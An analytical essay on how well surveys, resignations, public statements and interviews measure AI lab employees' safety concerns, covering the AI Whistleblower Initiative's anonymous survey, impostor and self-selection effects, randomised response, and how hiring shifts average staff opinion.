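The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that campaigns for employee protections in AI, runs a survey meant to reach people who would not sign anything. It is open to any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI or Microsoft AI. AIWI developed the survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. The core questions take about five minutes, and an optional second part takes another ten. The questions cover what concerns staff might raise, what stops people from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and where staff can report them.

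AIWI says it records no IP addresses and uses no cookies, and it advises people to answer on their own device and a private network. Every question is optional, even the one about the respondent's employer. AIWI wants the answers for its own strategy and for research on how the labs handle risk. It says it won't rank companies, so nobody can help or hurt an employer by answering dishonestly. But a respondent who wants stronger whistleblower protection still has a reason to overstate the obstacles. AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results appear to be public yet.

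An anonymous survey of AI lab employees has to screen out outsiders without asking respondents to prove where they work. AIWI describes four checks: it recruits through channels that give some indication of who is answering, looks for odd patterns in how people move through the questionnaire, asks trivial questions that only insiders could answer, and afterwards removes responses that contradict themselves.

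None of these checks is very strong. A former employee or a friend of a current one could answer the trivia questions, and repeat responses from one person are hard to detect without cookies or IP addresses. The monitoring may also put off the people AIWI most wants to hear from. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" near the top of its page but says further down that it monitors "metadata on survey completion". The two phrases may refer to different data, but a nervous employee who reads both might well decide not to take the survey.

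A few impostors can distort a survey's results much more for rare experiences than for common ones. Suppose 300 employees and 30 outsiders fill in the survey, and the checks accept 90% of the employees and 20% of the outsiders. That leaves 270 employees and six impostors. If half of the employees say they have had a safety concern and all six impostors do too, the result is 51% instead of 50%. But if only 5% of the employees say that a manager told them to drop a concern, and all six impostors claim the same, the result is 7%, and nearly a third of the reports are false. This is a serious problem for surveys about whistleblowing, which are mostly meant to measure rare and serious events.

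Tougher checks would exclude more impostors but also more real employees, probably the newest ones, who know less office trivia. That could be a serious loss at companies hiring as quickly as Anthropic.

One way to soften the trade-off is to split the work between two organisations. The first would check each person's employment and issue a single-use code, and the second would collect the answers without seeing who received which code. Each person could then answer only once, but respondents would have to trust the two organisations not to compare their records.

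A second method, randomised response, protects the answer instead of the identity. Each respondent secretly tosses a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. Nobody can then tell what any single "yes" means, even if the organisers know exactly who gave it. The overall result is still recoverable, since

observed share of "yes" = ½ + ½ × true share

If 60% say "yes", the true share is 20%. But in this example the survey would need six times as many respondents as a direct question to achieve the same margin of error, which is difficult when few lab employees are willing to answer at all.

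Even if a survey could verify every respondent perfectly, self-selection could still skew its results. People who have faced obstacles to speaking up are likely to answer a survey about them, while the most frightened may not trust any form. Employers can also influence who answers. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, AIWI reports that an AI company sent it a cease-and-desist letter after AIWI ran a campaign asking the company's employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels. If staff there became warier of AIWI, its survey will underrepresent a company that reacted badly to questions about whistleblowing. Readers might not notice the gap, because respondents don't have to name their employer.

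### The claim that 82% stay silent

In October 2026, Movchan Agency published a survey of AI workers on its blog. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and that 54% had done so more than once. When asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% mentioned fear of losing shares in their company.

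The headline omits how many people answered, how the agency found them and who counts as an "AI worker". The definition matters most, because the term covers researchers who train models at OpenAI but also, arguably, marketing managers at firms that sell chatbots. If most respondents have jobs like the latter, weighting can't make the results representative of lab staff.

The question was also broader than the headline. It covered concerns about "safety, capability, or accuracy", so it would include an engineer who didn't mention that a product demonstration exaggerated the software's abilities, or someone who kept quiet in a meeting and emailed a manager afterwards.

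The answers also cover people's experience to date, and over several years even a rare event can happen to most people. If everyone had a 5% chance each month of holding back a concern, then after just under three years 82% would have done so at least once and about half more than once, which is close to what the survey found. The average person would have held back fewer than two times. Other patterns also fit the figures, including one in which a minority holds back every week. The survey would have been more informative if it had asked how often this happened in the past three months.

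Self-selection alone would not overturn the result. Even if people who had kept quiet were three times as likely to answer as others, the true share among whatever group the agency surveyed would still be 60%. The survey therefore supports the unsurprising claim that many people who work with AI have at some point kept a concern to themselves in a meeting, but it can't show how often employees of the leading labs suppress worries about safety.

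Mousicos also reports that 72% of respondents would personally support a pause on AI capabilities. Only about 4% of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind signed a letter making a much milder request. The figures are compatible, because the 4% is a minimum for support and ticking a box is easier than signing a letter. The survey respondents and the companies' staff are probably also very different groups of people.

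### Resignations, hiring and the average opinion

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned publicly and wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". He said that OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had absorbed it but believed they must get to superintelligence before less careful rivals. The first-day copy of the July letter lists Coxon among Anthropic's signers, but the next survey of the company's staff won't include him because he has left.

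If worried employees are more likely to leave, average concern among those who remain will fall. Hiring can lower it further. The table shows an invented company where worried employees put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% and everyone else puts it at 5%. During the year, 50 worried employees and 50 others leave. The company then hires 600 people, 60 of them worried.

| | Employees | Worried | Share worried | Average estimate |
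|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 9.0% |
| After the departures | 900 | 150 | 17% | 8.3% |
| After the hiring | 1,500 | 210 | 14% | 7.8% |

The average estimate falls by more than a point, and the share who are worried falls from 20% to 14%, but nobody has changed their mind, and the company employs ten more worried people than before. The company could truthfully announce that concern among staff had dropped by almost a third. If the newcomers had been more worried than the existing staff, the average could have risen without anyone changing their mind.

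At a real lab, hiring probably changes the share of employees who are worried much more than resignations over safety do. If 30% of 5,000 employees are worried and ten of them resign, the share falls by about a seventh of a percentage point. Suppose instead that half of Anthropic's 940 employees at the end of 2024 were worried, that all 940 stayed, and that a quarter of the people hired since are worried. The share would have fallen from 50% to 29% by September 2026.

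Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI, wrote after Coxon's resignation that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, surveys of all staff at a lab that hires many junior people will show less and less concern. His remark is one person's impression, but a company could test it by publishing survey results by seniority and year of joining. It could also ask departing employees the same questions.

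A resignation is better evidence of one person's views than a survey answer is, because the person gives up a salary and perhaps shares. But it is little evidence of how many colleagues agree, and those who stay may also be worried. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded to Coxon by putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Nolan calls this close to the 10% from AI Impacts' question about losing control of AI, but that question had no deadline and was not limited to extinction, so Hubinger's estimate is considerably more alarming.

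Other employees then went public. The Irish Times, carrying a New York Times report based partly on interviews with a dozen AI company employees, quotes a message from an Anthropic group chat: "It's what we've all been saying." The "we" refers to people who chose to chat about AI risk with each other. Several employees said that staff were urging executives to pause, which is good evidence that the worry exists at several companies and that executives have heard it, but twelve interviews can't show how common it is.

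People can also make more public statements without being more worried. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI told the newspaper that people had long kept quiet for fear of seeming too alarmist. Within days, Amodei published an essay calling for AI development to slow down, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, quickly agreed. That presumably eased the fear, since employees at their companies who called for a slowdown were now agreeing with their boss.

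### Interviews and testimonials

Unlike a count of petition signatures, interviews can show why people hold their views. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that does AI research. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left one, and nine were academics. The rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

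Twenty of the 25 people interviewed called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They said this almost a year before the Hugging Face incident, so the incident can't have created the concern behind the July letter, though it may have spread that concern. But the 25 are not a representative sample of AI researchers. The interviewers invited 182 people, many of them found through papers and workshops on self-improving AI or on AI that helps with research. Ten of the 25 came through personal contacts and recommendations from other participants. The interviewers asked participants to recommend people who might disagree with them, which is a sensible way to collect a range of arguments but makes the percentages hard to interpret.

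The clearest division was between company researchers and academics. Most researchers at the leading companies saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Every participant from the companies had thought about the subject, and they said their colleagues discussed it regularly and that their leaders encouraged this. Some academics had hardly considered it, and one participant said a researcher who raised it at a university risked looking like a crackpot.

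The participants suggested several reasons for the division. One said that people inside the labs had watched sceptical arguments fail year after year. Others pointed out that "deep believers" leave universities to join the labs, and that the labs have investors to impress. The four former lab employees, who had seen the models from inside, had mixed views on how clear the path was. Four people are too few to show whether access to the models or the influence of an employer explains the division.

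Even the main comparison includes only 16 people. Suppose that six of the seven company researchers and four of the nine academics had seen a clear path. If the two groups really thought alike, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in seven. Field and colleagues make no claim about how common each view is among AI researchers in general.

Counting opinions from conversations also takes judgement. According to the paper's abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies to increasingly keep their most capable research models for internal use. In the results, half of the 20 who clearly addressed the question expected this, a fifth expected public release, and the others gave more complicated answers. The two counts may rest on slightly different questions. Field developed the categories alone, and the team used Claude to sort the participants' positions for the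 charts. No second person coded the transcripts to see whether the results agreed.

The interviews are most useful for the reasoning they record. Almost all participants favoured more transparency, but they disagreed about "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments. One company researcher said that verifying compliance would be "a nightmare", and others feared that any precise threshold would miss the real danger. A researcher with these doubts could have signed a letter asking for better tools and still oppose a treaty that used them.

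Video testimonials, such as those collected by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, also let people explain themselves at length. Appearing on camera takes more commitment than signing a letter, and the organisers decide whom to approach and what to publish. A viewer can learn what a particular researcher fears and judge whether the argument is convincing, but can't tell from ten such videos whether most people in the field agree with the speakers or only those ten hold that view.
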